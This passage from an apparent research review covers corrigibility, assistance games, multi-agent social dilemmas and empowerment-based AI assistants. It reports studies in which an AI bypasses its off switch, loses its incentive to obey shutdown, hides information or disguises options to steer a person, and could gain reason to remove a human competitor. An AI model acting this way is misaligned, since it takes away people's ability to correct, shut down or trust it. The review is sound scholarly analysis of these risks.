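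An AI is sometimes right to overrule people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident AI would treat a competent adult the same way. Designers cannot avoid this simply by making the AI extremely uncertain. In simulations, the AI produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the AI had more actions to choose from.

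In the game, the human is also the AI's only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an AI with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide by itself. The model also attaches no penalty to interrupting the human. At 95% confidence, the AI gains only 0.15 by waiting for a human who makes no mistakes, so a penalty larger than that would remove its incentive to wait.

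### When the AI starts with the wrong beliefs

The AI's calculation is reliable only if its prior is accurate. Suppose the action in the example is good 60% of the time, but the AI's prior puts the probability at 95%. The AI will act at once, expecting to earn 1.75, but will earn 0 on average instead of the 0.72 it would have earned by waiting for the fallible human. If the prior gives zero probability to the action being harmful, no evidence can change that, and the AI will attribute any attempt to switch it off to human error.

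In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs scenarios in which programmers' mistakes in the reward function remove the AI's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argues that obedience should depend on something smaller, such as a single module that engineers have verified, rather than on the whole prior and reward function being right. This objection is serious because shutdown matters most when designers have made a mistake, and the same mistake can remove the AI's incentive to obey.

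Corrigibility is the property of letting people correct an AI or switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent that maximises a single reward function can meet five standard conditions for corrigibility across a class of environments in which the agent can permanently replace its rewards with a high constant. It proposes giving the agent separate reward functions in strict order of priority, so that safety always comes before the task. An ideal assistance-game AI aims to maximise the human's actual reward, so it should gain nothing by tampering with a reward signal. But an AI trained on such a signal may have learned to pursue the signal itself.

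A prior can also be wrong more mildly, by giving the human's true goal a low probability. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that this can make a robot impossible to correct, and that a better way of interpreting the human's actions may fix this.

In one example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. They start with two blocks, one on top of the other. The human adds a block, then the robot adds one. The low shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The team gains 1 point for each correctly placed block and loses 1 point for each misplaced one.

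A literal-minded robot assumes that the human builds as if working alone. Someone who wants the low shape will then always place a block at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape will do so half the time. If the robot's prior probability for the low shape is *b*, a block at the side raises it to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This probability is more than one half only if *b* is above 1/3. If *b* is 0.2, the probability rises to only 1/3, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. A human who wanted the low shape can't prevent this, because starting with a block on top would only convince the robot that the goal was the tall shape.

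A pragmatic robot takes into account that the human chooses actions for their effect on the robot. Someone who wants the tall shape does better to start on top, because that makes the goal clear even to a literal-minded robot. Starting at the side increases the risk that the robot will put its own block there too. The pragmatic robot therefore infers from a block at the side that the human wants the low shape. If the human is fully rational, the robot becomes certain of the goal after one move, whatever nonzero probability it gave that goal beforehand.

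"Corrigible" has a narrower meaning here than in the off-switch game. The human can change which goal the robot pursues, but there is no off switch that the robot could disable. The proof covers games in which each goal has its own signalling action and signalling does not reduce the human's reward. It also assumes that the human reasons about the robot in the way the robot expects.

If people do not reason this way, the pragmatic robot can do worse than the literal-minded one. Suppose the low shape is the goal 20% of the time and the human builds as if alone. The literal-minded robot always completes the tall shape and averages 1.6 points. The pragmatic robot gets every low shape right but half of the tall ones wrong, and averages 1.2. If the human signaled as expected, the pragmatic robot would average the full 2 points.

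Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to the human's actions even when its model of the human is inaccurate, and so gives the human more control over the outcome. Another approach trains the AI directly to increase the human's empowerment, a measure of how much the human's actions influence future states.

### When each side has private information

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. In practice, each may have information that the other lacks. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure an assistance-game AI will shut down whenever an attentive human would ask it to. One condition is that the AI knows what the human has observed.

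Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show what can happen when each side knows something different. A human wants to delete some files with the AI's help. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both:

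| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, a human with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code would be worth −1 on average, and a human with version 2.0 should approve, because it would be worth 2. The overall average is 1. The pair does better, averaging (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4, if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The best policy therefore has the AI bypass the off switch half the time, even though the human is rational and both agents want the same thing.

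If the AI could tell the human which code it had, it could always wait. The human would approve only the two good combinations, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the AI can communicate everything it has observed, at least one best policy has it always defer. But if the AI can communicate only part of what it knows, it can end up deferring less than if it could not communicate at all.

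Giving the human more information can also make the AI defer to them less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always defers if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the full number, the best policy has the AI run one type of code without asking. When the AI does defer, the human can infer that the code is of the other type, which is useful only if they know their exact version. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

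These policies maximise the payoff that both agents share, so the human benefits by that measure. Garber and colleagues see a danger when the payoff function omits something the person cares about. An AI that bypasses the off switch to maximise an incomplete payoff also removes the person's chance to object.

An AI with the human's goal may even have reason to hide information from the human. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, define an interfering action as one that gives the human less information than another available action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward. They identify three reasons a perfectly aligned AI might take such an action.

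An AI may hide some facts to convey others. Suppose a person is choosing among ten versions of a software package, and only the AI knows which ones will work with the person's other software. If it cannot tell the person, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. A person who assumes the list is complete will then choose a version that works, and one who knows the AI's policy can also tell why the others are missing.

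The AI may also interfere to learn what the person wants. For example, suppose a person must choose between two similar computers, and the AI would learn nothing from the choice about a preference it will need to know later. The AI can make one computer look like a different type and see which the person picks. This is close to what most people would call deception, though the AI does it to serve the person better.

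Finally, the AI may simplify a decision for someone who makes mistakes. Emmons and colleagues compare a long manual with a short summary. One of two settings is useless, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while the summary leaves out how much. Their simulated person makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value. With the manual, this person earns 3.86 on average, losing most when the better setting is worth only 1. With the summary, the person expects the better setting to be worth 4 and earns 3.93 on average.

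Free and reliable communication in both directions removes the first two reasons, but the third can arise even when neither side has private information. Emmons and colleagues simulated a person choosing among five products with an AI's help. When the person chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four of the products, in effect choosing for the person. So sharing a goal does not guarantee that the human keeps control, especially if the AI judges the human to be unreliable.

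### Learning to work together

Communication helps only if both agents attach the same meaning to a message. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a human and an assistant could develop shared meanings through repeated play. In each of T rounds, the human sees a goal, which can differ from round to round, and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the goal, and responds. Both then receive and observe the same reward, between 0 and 1.

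They measure success by assistance regret, which compares the rewards the pair collected with those of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight:

Regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward collected)

With α = 1, the benchmark is the best pair's full reward. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set α to 1 − 1/e, so their benchmark is about 63% of that reward.

Their algorithms keep this regret over T rounds to the order of T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The human's algorithm computes a good joint plan from the goals seen so far, follows its own part and changes the plan rarely. The assistant learns separately which response works best after each human action, and adapts when the plan changes.

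The regret falls to order T^(1/2) if the two agents agree on a code before they start. The human can then announce a new plan through a sequence of ordinary actions, so the assistant does not have to discover it by trial and error. Halving the average shortfall now takes only four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

The factor of 63% comes from the difficulty of choosing what each signal should mean. Suppose the human has five signals, and each of the assistant's actions satisfies only some goals. The assistant can attach one action to each signal, so the human and assistant do best with the five actions that together satisfy the most goals. Finding those five actions is the maximum coverage problem from computer science.

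A simple method for that problem repeatedly adds the action that satisfies the most goals not yet covered. With *k* signals, each choice closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap to the best possible coverage, so the gap after *k* choices is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of that coverage. This fraction is below 1/e, or about 37%, for every *k*. Guaranteeing a gap below any constant fraction smaller than 1/e is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this to prove that no efficient learning algorithm can achieve a better factor in assistance games unless RP = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check has a fast randomised algorithm.

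The 63% is a worst-case guarantee, so a pair may do much better in a particular game. Programs such as AssistanceZero play larger assistance games well in practice without such a guarantee. A bigger limitation is that the guarantee holds only if the human also follows an algorithm, which includes calculating the joint plan.

The guarantee also requires that the sequence of goals not depend on how the agents play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that if an adversary can choose each new goal after seeing the earlier rounds, regret against the best pair's full reward can grow in proportion to T. With three goals and two signals, it can be at least T/6, so the average shortfall never disappears. People's preferences are unlikely to change in the most damaging way, but an assistant that people use every day may well influence what they want, and the guarantee does not cover that case.

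## The case that the incentives of the situation decide

Two people who each want as many apples as possible can pick side by side in a full orchard but quarrel over the last tree. Their goals are the same in both cases, and only the supply differs. Some researchers think this holds for people and AI systems too, so neither cooperation nor competition is the default. In their view, the agents' behaviour depends on what each can gain by helping or harming the other, and on which behaviour they manage to learn.

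In an assistance game, the agents cooperate because they share a reward function, while Harris and Suo's agents prefer conflicting states when their reward functions are unrelated. Researchers who stress incentives often hold each agent's goal fixed and change the environment instead. If the same goals lead to peace in one environment and aggression in another, the goals alone cannot explain the difference.

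### Greed and fear

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent has a reason to defect even though both would do better if both cooperated. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, define it with four payoffs. Each agent gets the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a social dilemma if these conditions hold:

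1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the only cooperator.
3. 2R > T + S: cooperating together beats taking turns to exploit each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The last condition gives the agents a reason to defect. When T > R, an agent does better by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating, a motive Leibo and colleagues call greed. When P > S, an agent that expects the other to defect does better by defecting too, a motive they call fear. Three classic games differ in which of these motives they contain.

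| | R | T | S | P | Motive to defect | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Greed and fear | Both defect |
| **Chicken** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Greed | One defects, one cooperates |
| **Stag Hunt** | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Fear | Both cooperate, or both defect |

In the Stag Hunt, an agent that trusts the other has no reason to defect, so reassurance may be enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains by defecting even when it is certain the other will cooperate.

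Cooperating in a Markov game may take hundreds of steps, so Leibo and colleagues apply the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to policies rather than to single actions. They pick a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and count policies below one threshold as cooperative and those above another as defecting. R, T, S and P are the utilities the agents get when they follow these policies from a given starting state. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the four values satisfy the conditions above for at least one starting state.

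### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues built two such games at DeepMind in 2017. Each agent used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward from each available action. By default the networks had two hidden layers of 32 units each, which is tiny by current standards. Each agent learned from its own rewards and treated the other as part of the environment.

In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each from a shared patch. Either can fire a beam, and an agent hit twice disappears from the game for a set time. Hitting the other agent earns no points, so an agent's only reason to do it is to have the apples to itself for a while. Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a removed agent stayed out, and trained the agents for 40 million steps in each setting.

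The agents fired often when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and a hit removed the rival only briefly. Their reward functions were the same throughout. This result is the strongest evidence for the view that incentives decide, because it shows two agents with separate interests moving between peace and conflict as the supply of a resource changes.

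Leibo and colleagues matched peaceful policies from the plentiful settings against aggressive ones from the scarce settings and recorded the payoffs to find out which dilemma the agents faced. Most of the dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. An agent did better when both were aggressive than when it alone was peaceful, because two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples.

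In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are close. Raising the bonus for a joint capture, or widening the distance that counts as close, led to more joint captures. Some wolves cooperated by meeting first and then hunting together, while others found the prey on their own and waited for their partner.

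Making the networks larger had opposite effects in the two games. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) reports that agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering, however scarce the apples were. In Wolfpack, agents with larger networks cooperated more. This is because a larger network helps agents learn the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering that is defection, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and in Wolfpack it is cooperation, since hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone.

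A table of payoffs would not show this difference, because both games can produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Other changes to the agents shifted the rate of defection in the same direction in both games. Agents that learned from a store of a million past steps defected less than those with a store of 100,000, and agents with a longer planning horizon defected more.

These results don't show what would happen between a person and a much stronger AI, because the two agents in each game have the same actions and earn rewards in the same way. Leibo and colleagues explain that aggression disappears when apples grow back faster than one agent can collect them. An AI agent that collected apples ten times as fast could therefore make the same patch scarce, and would then have a reason to remove the human.

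### Giving agents a concern for fairness

If incentives decide, designers can promote cooperation by changing them. One approach is to add a concern for fairness to each agent's reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from behavioural economics. For *N* agents, the adjusted reward of agent *i* is

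U_i = r_i − e/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − g/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

where the sums run over the other agents *j*. The weight *e* sets how much the agent dislikes earning less than others, a simple form of envy. The weight *g* sets how much it dislikes earning more, a simple form of guilt.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma in the table, guilt reduces the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 4 to 4 − 4*g*. When *g* is above 0.25, this is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so the greed is gone and the game works like a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. Envy makes the fear worse, because it lowers a lone cooperator's payoff from 0 to −4*e*.

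In a Markov game, two agents may earn the same amount at different times. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which older rewards count for less. At each step, an agent's total is its current reward plus γλ times its previous total, where λ sets how quickly older rewards lose weight.

The experiments used groups of five agents. In a game called Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted water source, and cleaning earns no reward. When all five agents were modeled with guilt, two of them regularly cleaned. In Harvest, apples grow back only if some are left nearby, and one agent modeled with envy was enough to protect the supply. It fined agents that took too many apples, and each fine took 1 point from itself and 50 from the target. The fines greatly reduced the group's reward.

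Social value orientation is another way to build in a concern for others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, describe the split between an agent's reward and the average reward of the others as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

U_i = r_i − w × |θ_target − θ|

The agent loses reward, in proportion to the weight *w*, when the actual split differs from its target. A target of 0° assigns all the reward to the agent, 45° splits it equally, and 90° assigns it all to the others.

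In Cleanup, groups of agents with targets of 0° or 45° earned almost nothing, while groups with a target of 90° earned a combined 564 on average. The 45° groups probably did poorly partly because a group in which nobody earns anything is perfectly equal. Populations with a mixture of targets around 75° did best in Cleanup, earning 1,939. In a version of Harvest, however, they earned 1,168, less than the 1,553 earned by uniformly altruistic groups. In the altruistic groups, a few agents collected most of the rewards.

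Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained agents to value both other agents' rewards and equality. In Cleanup and Harvest, these agents earned more in total, and shared it more equally, than inequity-averse agents. Altruism mainly led agents to contribute, while fairness led them to match each other's contributions.

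Agents with these concerns are easy to exploit. Hughes and colleagues found that guilt sustained cooperation only when most agents in the group had it. An AI agent can't count on a person to feel guilt, so it may need to make its cooperation conditional on the person's.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that does this without seeing the other's rewards. The agent predicts how the other will respond to each of its actions. It then estimates what it would expect to earn in the other's place, multiplies that by *k*, and adds the result to its own expected reward. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, if the agent expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*k* and defecting is worth 4 + 0*k*, so cooperating is better when *k* is above 1/3.

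Subtracting the second term produces a policy that punishes the other agent. Morri and colleagues' agent learns both policies and switches between them depending on how the other agent behaves. One such agent could get ordinary learning agents to cooperate when they would otherwise have ended up defecting. But the method requires both agents to have the same actions and to rank the outcomes in the same way. A person and an AI system with many more options may not meet those requirements.

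### Contracts and outside payments

Agents can also agree to change each other's incentives. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract that moves reward between the agents depending on what they do. The contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Suppose the contract makes any defector pay the other agent 1.5. A lone defector and a lone cooperator now both end up with −1.5, and if both defect the payments cancel out. Each agent therefore does better by cooperating, whether the other cooperates (−1 instead of −1.5) or defects (−1.5 instead of −2). Both have a reason to sign, because each will get −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

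Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, with contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of any Markov game produces the highest possible total reward if the agents can observe the whole state and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent can gain by changing its policy from any state, which rules out empty threats.

The theorem does not guarantee that the agents divide the gain fairly. In the example, an AI agent that proposes the contract could add a signing fee of 1. The human agent would then get −2, the same as it would get by refusing, and the AI agent would get 0. The proof depends on the proposer taking the whole gain in this way. Letting both agents make proposals can bring back equilibria with a lower total reward. The model also changes the agents' rewards automatically, so neither agent can break a contract. A contract with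 a powerful AI system would need someone able to enforce it.

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best possible total at all three group sizes. Contracts also helped in a traffic game in which an ambulance loses 100 points for every step of delay and the cars ahead of it lose 1. A contract let the ambulance pay the cars to stay behind it. In two-agent Harvest, selfish agents without contracts did best. The grid was so large that they hardly interacted, which fits the finding from Gathering that abundant resources reduce conflict.

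An outside party can reward or penalise the agents instead. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, added a planning agent that gives two learners extra rewards and penalties after seeing what they do. The planner aims to maximise the sum of the learners' original rewards. Its incentives affect that sum only by changing what the learners do next, so it predicts each learner's next update and sets the incentives accordingly.

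The learners played 4,000 rounds, starting with a 25% chance of cooperating. Baumann and colleagues then turned the planning agent off and let them play another 4,000. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation at each stage, averaged over ten runs.

| | Without payments | With payments | After payments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| **Chicken** | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
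| **Stag Hunt** | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted in the Stag Hunt because neither agent gains by defecting from it. In the other two games, the incentive to defect returned as soon as the payments stopped. Keeping the planning agent on need not require large payments, though. It began by rewarding cooperation and later switched to punishing defection, which it seldom had to do because the learners rarely defected.

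These results depend on the planning agent knowing how the learners learn. When it had to estimate the effects of its payments from samples of play, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 61.3%, and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31. A planner dealing with people would have even less information.

### When the agents are unequal

Most of these methods assume that agents who behave alike receive similar rewards. That assumption fits a person and a more capable AI poorly. Demir and colleagues show how badly a concern for fairness can work when the assumption fails.

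In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence they receive. Each prisoner's payoffs are then rescaled so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1.

| | First-time offender | Repeat offender | Both after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | −1 | −6 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| **Only the first-time offender cooperates** | −3 | −5 | 0, 1 |
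| **Only the repeat offender cooperates** | 0 | −8 | 1, 0 |
| **Both defect** | −2 | −7 | 0.33, 0.33 |

If neither prisoner cares about fairness, each saves one year by defecting. Suppose instead that both are inequity-averse and judge inequity by their raw sentences. If both cooperate, the repeat offender serves five years more than the other. If the repeat offender defects instead, the gap shrinks to two years. The repeat offender's gain from defecting therefore rises from 1 to 1 + 3*e*, so the more it dislikes being behind, the more it gains by defecting.

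Guilt has the opposite effect on the first-time offender, whose gain from defecting falls to 1 − 3*g*. If *g* is above 1/3, the first-time offender cooperates and the repeat offender exploits it. The two then serve three and five years, eight in total, compared with seven if both had cooperated.

After rescaling, both prisoners score 0.67 for mutual cooperation, so neither has reason to envy the other. Demir and colleagues use the rescaled values only to compare the agents and leave each agent's own reward unchanged. A prisoner who exploits a cooperator then saves one year but incurs a guilt penalty of *g*, so mutual cooperation is stable when *g* is above 1.

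In longer games, the agents don't know their best and worst outcomes in advance, so each uses the highest and lowest running totals it has seen. Demir and colleagues also give agents with more influence a stronger social concern, and let agents learn how others are doing from the agents they can see.

They tested these changes in Coins, where two agents of different colours collect coins of both colours. Normally, an agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, and the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was its colour. In the unequal version, one agent earns 1.5 points per coin and loses 3 when a coin of its colour is taken, while the other earns 0.5 and loses 1.

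Plain Q-learners took every coin they could and ended with an average return of zero. Gains and losses cancel if each agent takes the same number of coins and half are the wrong colour. For every two coins each agent takes, the high earner gains 3 and loses 3, while the low earner gains 1 and loses 1. Ordinary inequity aversion helped somewhat, though less with the high earner. With the changes, both agents learned to collect only their own coins.

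In Harvest, five of the ten agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5, and any agent could remove another for 25 steps with a beam. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners received such large penalties for falling behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Under ordinary social value orientation with a target of 45°, the low earners targeted the high earners with the beam, because removing them narrowed the gap. Demir and colleagues' changes got the low earners moving again and ended the targeted attacks.

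The same changes helped when the agents earned equal rewards but had unequal abilities. In one version of Harvest, half of the agents had a wider beam. Ordinary inequity aversion raised returns but widened the gap between the two groups, while the adjusted version removed the gap. Demir and colleagues ran each experiment ten times. They tested the changes together and chose the extra weights by hand, so it is unclear how much the rescaling contributed.

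Rescaling also rests on a judgement about what is fair. It treats the repeat offender's five extra years as a given. If an AI system could gain vastly more than a person, an outcome with equal rescaled scores could leave the person with very little. Comparing raw rewards would show that gap, but might also lead the person to defect.

### People playing with learning partners

The agents in these studies are all programs. In *Understanding Human-AI Cooperation Through Game-Theory and Reinforcement Learning Models*, Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues recruited 226 people online to play against reinforcement learning agents. The Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs from the contract example, was played by 103 of them, and the other 123 played Hawk-Dove. In Hawk-Dove, both players get 0 if they stay peaceful and −2 if both attack, while a lone attacker takes 1 point from the other. It is a version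 of Chicken, with greed but no fear, although taking turns to attack gives each player the same average score as staying peaceful.

Each person played three games of ten turns with one partner. The partner used deep Q-learning or one of two methods that adjust a policy directly, vanilla policy gradient and proximal policy optimisation. Schelble and colleagues scored every turn from 1, when both players defected, to 4, when both cooperated.

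The median score was 2.98 in Hawk-Dove and 2.7 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a regression on the game and the partner's learning method, Hawk-Dove raised the score by 0.33. Compared with proximal policy optimisation, a deep Q-learning partner raised it by 0.47, while a vanilla policy gradient partner raised it by 0.09, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Together, the two factors explained 21% of the variation in scores.

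Both results fit the view that incentives and learning matter, but three things weaken the evidence. The two games had different stories as well as different payoffs, so the stories may account for some of the effect. The scale counts a turn as 3 if only the person cooperated and 2 if only the AI did, so a person who cooperated on every turn with an AI that always defected would score 3, above the median in both games. The AI's reward also reflected the pair's joint performance, so the AI was not playing only for itself.

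Bargaining shows more clearly who gains. In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 129 people played 547 games of a negotiation task for real money. A deep Q-learning agent trained through self-play did well partly by driving the human's average reward down to 5.86. Only an agent designed to bargain fairly achieved a combined reward with its human partner comparable to that of two people playing together.

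People may also treat a cooperative AI differently from a cooperative person. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine experiments in which people played social dilemmas with a human or an AI partner. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, but were less willing to cooperate with it in return. Whether a partner is labelled human or AI may matter less in groups. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), groups of three people and a bot played a game about contributing to a shared fund. The group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but the bot's label did not.

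Conversation can change behaviour without changing the payoffs. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them with the language model GPT-5.2. A free-form chat before the first round raised cooperation with the AI from 49% to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. With chat, people cooperated with the AI at least as much as with another person, but they tended to reciprocate a human partner's behaviour and to cooperate with the AI unconditionally. Unconditional cooperation worked because the AI rarely defected first, but it would leave people open to exploitation by an AI that did.

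## The case for making human power the AI's goal

A person locked in a room is usually better off with the door open, whatever they want to do next. An AI that unlocks the door can therefore help without knowing the person's goal. Some researchers want to build assistants on this principle by making the human's power the AI's objective. Power here means how much the human can influence events, or how many different goals the human could reach.

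An AI whose goal is human power would have a direct reason to avoid the outcome of Harris and Suo's experiments, where an AI with unrelated goals tended to value positions in which the human could achieve less. It would also avoid a weakness of assistance games, in which an AI with a poor prior can misread what the human wants. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, add that people's goals change and that behaviour often fits several goals equally well, so even careful observation may not reveal the right one. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, compare a good assistant to a good parent, who helps a child make choices that matter rather than prescribing the best outcome.

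### Measuring influence in bits

Most of this work measures the human's influence by empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Unlike POWER, it involves no reward functions at all. The empowerment of a state is

E(s) = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and S′ is the state that follows. H(S′) is the uncertainty about that state for someone who does not know the action, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty for someone who does. The difference, I, is the mutual information between A and S′, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions.

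Suppose a human agent has four actions, and each leads to a different outcome. If the human picks at random, the four outcomes are equally likely, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which one will occur. Knowing the action removes all of that uncertainty, so the human's empowerment is 2 bits. Now suppose the AI acts so that the first two actions lead to one outcome and the last two lead to another. Only two equally likely outcomes remain, so the human's empowerment falls to 1 bit.

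The AI can reduce the human's empowerment just as much by being unpredictable. Suppose a coin toss decides between outcomes 1 and 2 after either of the human's first two actions, and between outcomes 3 and 4 after either of the last two. All four outcomes are still possible, but 1 bit of uncertainty remains after the human acts, so empowerment is again 1 bit. If the AI determines the outcome regardless of what the human does, empowerment is zero.

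Myers and colleagues use a variant called effective empowerment, which drops the maximum and uses the human's actual policy. It is easier to estimate because the assistant needs data only on what the human does. But a human who always takes the first of the four actions has an effective empowerment of zero, even if the other three would have worked.

### Assistants that never infer a goal

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) compared an empowerment-based assistant with assistants that infer the human's goal. A simulated human stood on a grid, surrounded by blocks too heavy for it to move. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know where the human wanted to go. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals. These are the results when the human started in the centre with a block on each side.

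| Assistant | Human reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| **Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one** | 100% | 2.57 |
| **Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong** | 55% | 3.3 |
| **Infers the goal from every space on the grid** | 50% | 2.27 |
| **Increases the human's empowerment** | 100% | 4.8 |
| **Knows the goal** | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference worked best when the list of candidate goals was short and correct. When the list was wrong or long, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the human's goal. The human then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and the two stayed stuck until the trial timed out. The empowerment-based assistant avoided this because moving the block would give the human more room, but it helped more slowly because it wasn't aiming for any particular place.

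Du and colleagues also tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's controls but could not see the landing site. Each person played 50 rounds with an ordinary copilot, trained on the game's rewards, and 50 with a copilot that also received a bonus for empowerment. Players landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the other.

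True empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the bonus measured how widely the lander's final positions varied across ten random simulated flights. Because the player and the copilot steered the same craft, the bonus rewarded a lander that was easy to control, regardless of which of them controlled it. Players rated the task as easier with the second copilot. They also reported somewhat more control over the lander, but that difference was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of survey questions.

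This stand-in for empowerment works poorly in larger environments. Myers and colleagues replaced it with two learned predictions of the future, only one of which takes the human's current action into account. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two predictions give to a later state. If the human's action makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. If the action doubles the state's probability, the reward is one bit.

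On a grid with two blocks, this method eventually did as well as Du and colleagues', though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random, while the new one kept working. Myers and colleagues then tried Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate human play took the place of the human cook. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

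| Kitchen | Learned empowerment | Inferring the human's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| **Cramped Room** | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to wait for the human to put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. It did this because it gave the human's choice of pot more effect.

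Myers and colleagues also proved a link between empowerment and reward:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × (human's average reward)

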